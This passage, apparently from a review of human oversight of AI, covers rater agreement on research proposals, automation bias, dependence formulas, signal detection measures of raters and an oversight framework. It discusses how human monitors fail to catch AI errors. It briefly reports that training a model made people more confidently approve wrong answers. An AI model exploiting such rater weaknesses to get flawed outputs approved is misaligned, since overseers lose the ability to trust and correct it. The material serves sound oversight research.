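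Before discussion, they matched 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time when the researcher was highly confident, but only 49% of the time overall. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements to trust without making them better judges in general.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

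The 77% is an agreement rate. If each pair has a better proposal and the researchers err independently, the formula for two raters puts the accuracy of each at about 87%. If they share the same wrong ideas about what makes research promising, they could be much less accurate than that. The method of comparison, on the other hand, lowers the agreement rate. When two proposals answered different questions, often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from two people, one of whom might be stricter. The pairs are also unusually clear, so an expert choosing between two typical proposals would probably do worse.

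AISI's agenda includes the question of whether developers should give more weight to labels from confident raters. The TASTE results suggest that they should. But in Wen and colleagues' passage task, training the model made people more likely to approve a wrong answer with complete confidence, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became surer of wrong answers as they researched them. Giving confident raters more weight seems useful when raters disagree for their own reasons, but risky when the same persuasive text has influenced all of them.

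### Automation bias in human reliability analysis

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), presented at a July 2026 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, proposes treating automation bias as a separate risk factor when people use AI to review safety evidence. Stein distinguishes errors of omission, where the reviewer overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where the reviewer follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it. In the database example, an AI that lists the flaws in two answers could cause an error of omission by leaving out the lost orders, even if everything it stated was true.

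Most of the measurements that Stein cites come from medicine. In one large randomised study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11. Explaining the biased advice made no significant difference. If human accuracy in a programme rose by 4 points when its AI was accurate and fell by 11 when it wasn't, the AI would have to be accurate on more than about 73% of cases to help on average.

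Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's, at least for findings that matter to safety. Stein also recommends that organisations hold some reviews without AI, to keep people's skills up, and track how often reviewers accept the AI's suggestions and how many planted errors they catch. Adding more reviewers is less promising, because teams in earlier experiments were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. The proposals are sensible, but they include no multiplier for calculating a human error probability.

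THERP's dependence formula might fill the gap, with the AI's error as the first error and the person's as the second. In Recchia and colleagues' study with GPT-3.5, people were wrong 44% of the time before consulting the model, and 62.5% of the time afterwards on questions it had got wrong. If their unaided error rate on those particular questions was also 44%, then:

$$d = \frac{0.625 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} = 0.33$$

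That figure lies between moderate and high dependence. If the model's mistakes fell on questions that people also found harder, the true figure is lower. The formula also leaves out the benefit of good advice, which cut people's error rate to about 18% on the questions the model got right.

Other recent HRA work does not model the AI. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, analyses the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which flight software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The paper calculates that stress and poor attention raised the probability of one crew error from 0.00029 to 0.0008, but leaves the failure modes of AI systems to future work. The pilots were trying to counteract the automation, so the case is of little use for studying people who trust it too much.

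### Ability to tell good from bad, and readiness to object

A rater can miss a flaw because sound and flawed outputs look alike, or because the rater is reluctant to reject outputs. A single human error probability (HEP) can't distinguish these causes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, measures them separately. It uses two proportions: *H*, the share of flawed outputs that the rater rejects, and *F*, the share of sound outputs that the rater rejects.

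$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first result, *d′*, measures how well the rater tells flawed outputs from sound ones, and is 0 for a rater who is guessing. It is unrelated to the *d* in the dependence formula. The second, *c*, is 0 for a rater who leans neither way and rises as the rater becomes more reluctant to object. The table shows three imaginary raters and their overall accuracy on a batch in which 10% of outputs are flawed.

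| Rater | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | *d′* | *c* | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| Ben | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 81% |
| Cara | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 83% |

Ana and Ben are equally able. Ben has much better overall accuracy because he objects less and most outputs are sound, but he misses half of the flawed ones. Rewarding accuracy would teach Ana to be more like Ben. Telling Ben to be more suspicious would make him more like Ana, and he would raise more false alarms. To make either of them more like Cara, the programme would have to improve what they know or can see, for instance by showing them good evidence.

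The same calculation helps to explain why Recchia and colleagues' participants couldn't beat 75% accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 study, participants disagreed with the model's original answer on 37.5% of the questions it had got wrong and about 18% of those it had got right. That gives a *d′* of 0.6, meaning they weren't good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a *c* of 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to disagree. With a *d′* that low and a model that is right 75% of the time, the best anyone could do is to disagree almost never, which gives an accuracy just over 75%.

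Accuracy is the wrong target if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. If it does three times as much, the best *c* in this example falls to 0. People would then catch 62% of the model's errors and wrongly reject 38% of its correct answers. Their accuracy would drop to 62%, but they would do less harm overall than if they agreed with everything.

These figures are rough because they pool people with different abilities and assume that the evidence for sound and flawed answers varies by the same amount. A labelling programme should include known sound outputs alongside its planted errors. If raters start to miss more flaws after a round of training, the programme can then use the rate of false alarms to tell whether they have become less willing to object or the flaws have become harder to see.

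### A framework for human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also treat monitoring an AI system as signal detection. They define human oversight as deliberate activity by people who monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so signing off on outputs is not enough. Oversight works at three levels: one person may correct individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns across many outputs, and compliance staff enforce the rules. Mainly developers would notice gradual changes such as a rising HEP, because a rater who sees one answer at a time cannot.

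The framework lists three conditions for successful monitoring and two for intervention. For the two answers about moving a shop's database, they would be:

- **Information is available:** the rater can see every step of answer B, and has a reference to check it against.
- **The rater detects it:** the rater notices that the copying happens while the shop is open.
- **The rater interprets it correctly:** the rater realises that new orders will be lost.
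- **The rater is able to act:** the rater has the authority and the confidence to reject the better-written answer.
- **Intervention is feasible:** the screen and the time limit allow the rater to reject the answer or pass it to a specialist.

The middle three conditions are close to detection, understanding and decision-making in IDHEAS-ECA, and an analyst could estimate an HEP for each. The framework itself includes no probabilities. If each condition held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold 59% of the time.

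Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the checking to the other. The researchers tested whether the template is usable, but did not measure whether overseers who use it catch more errors.
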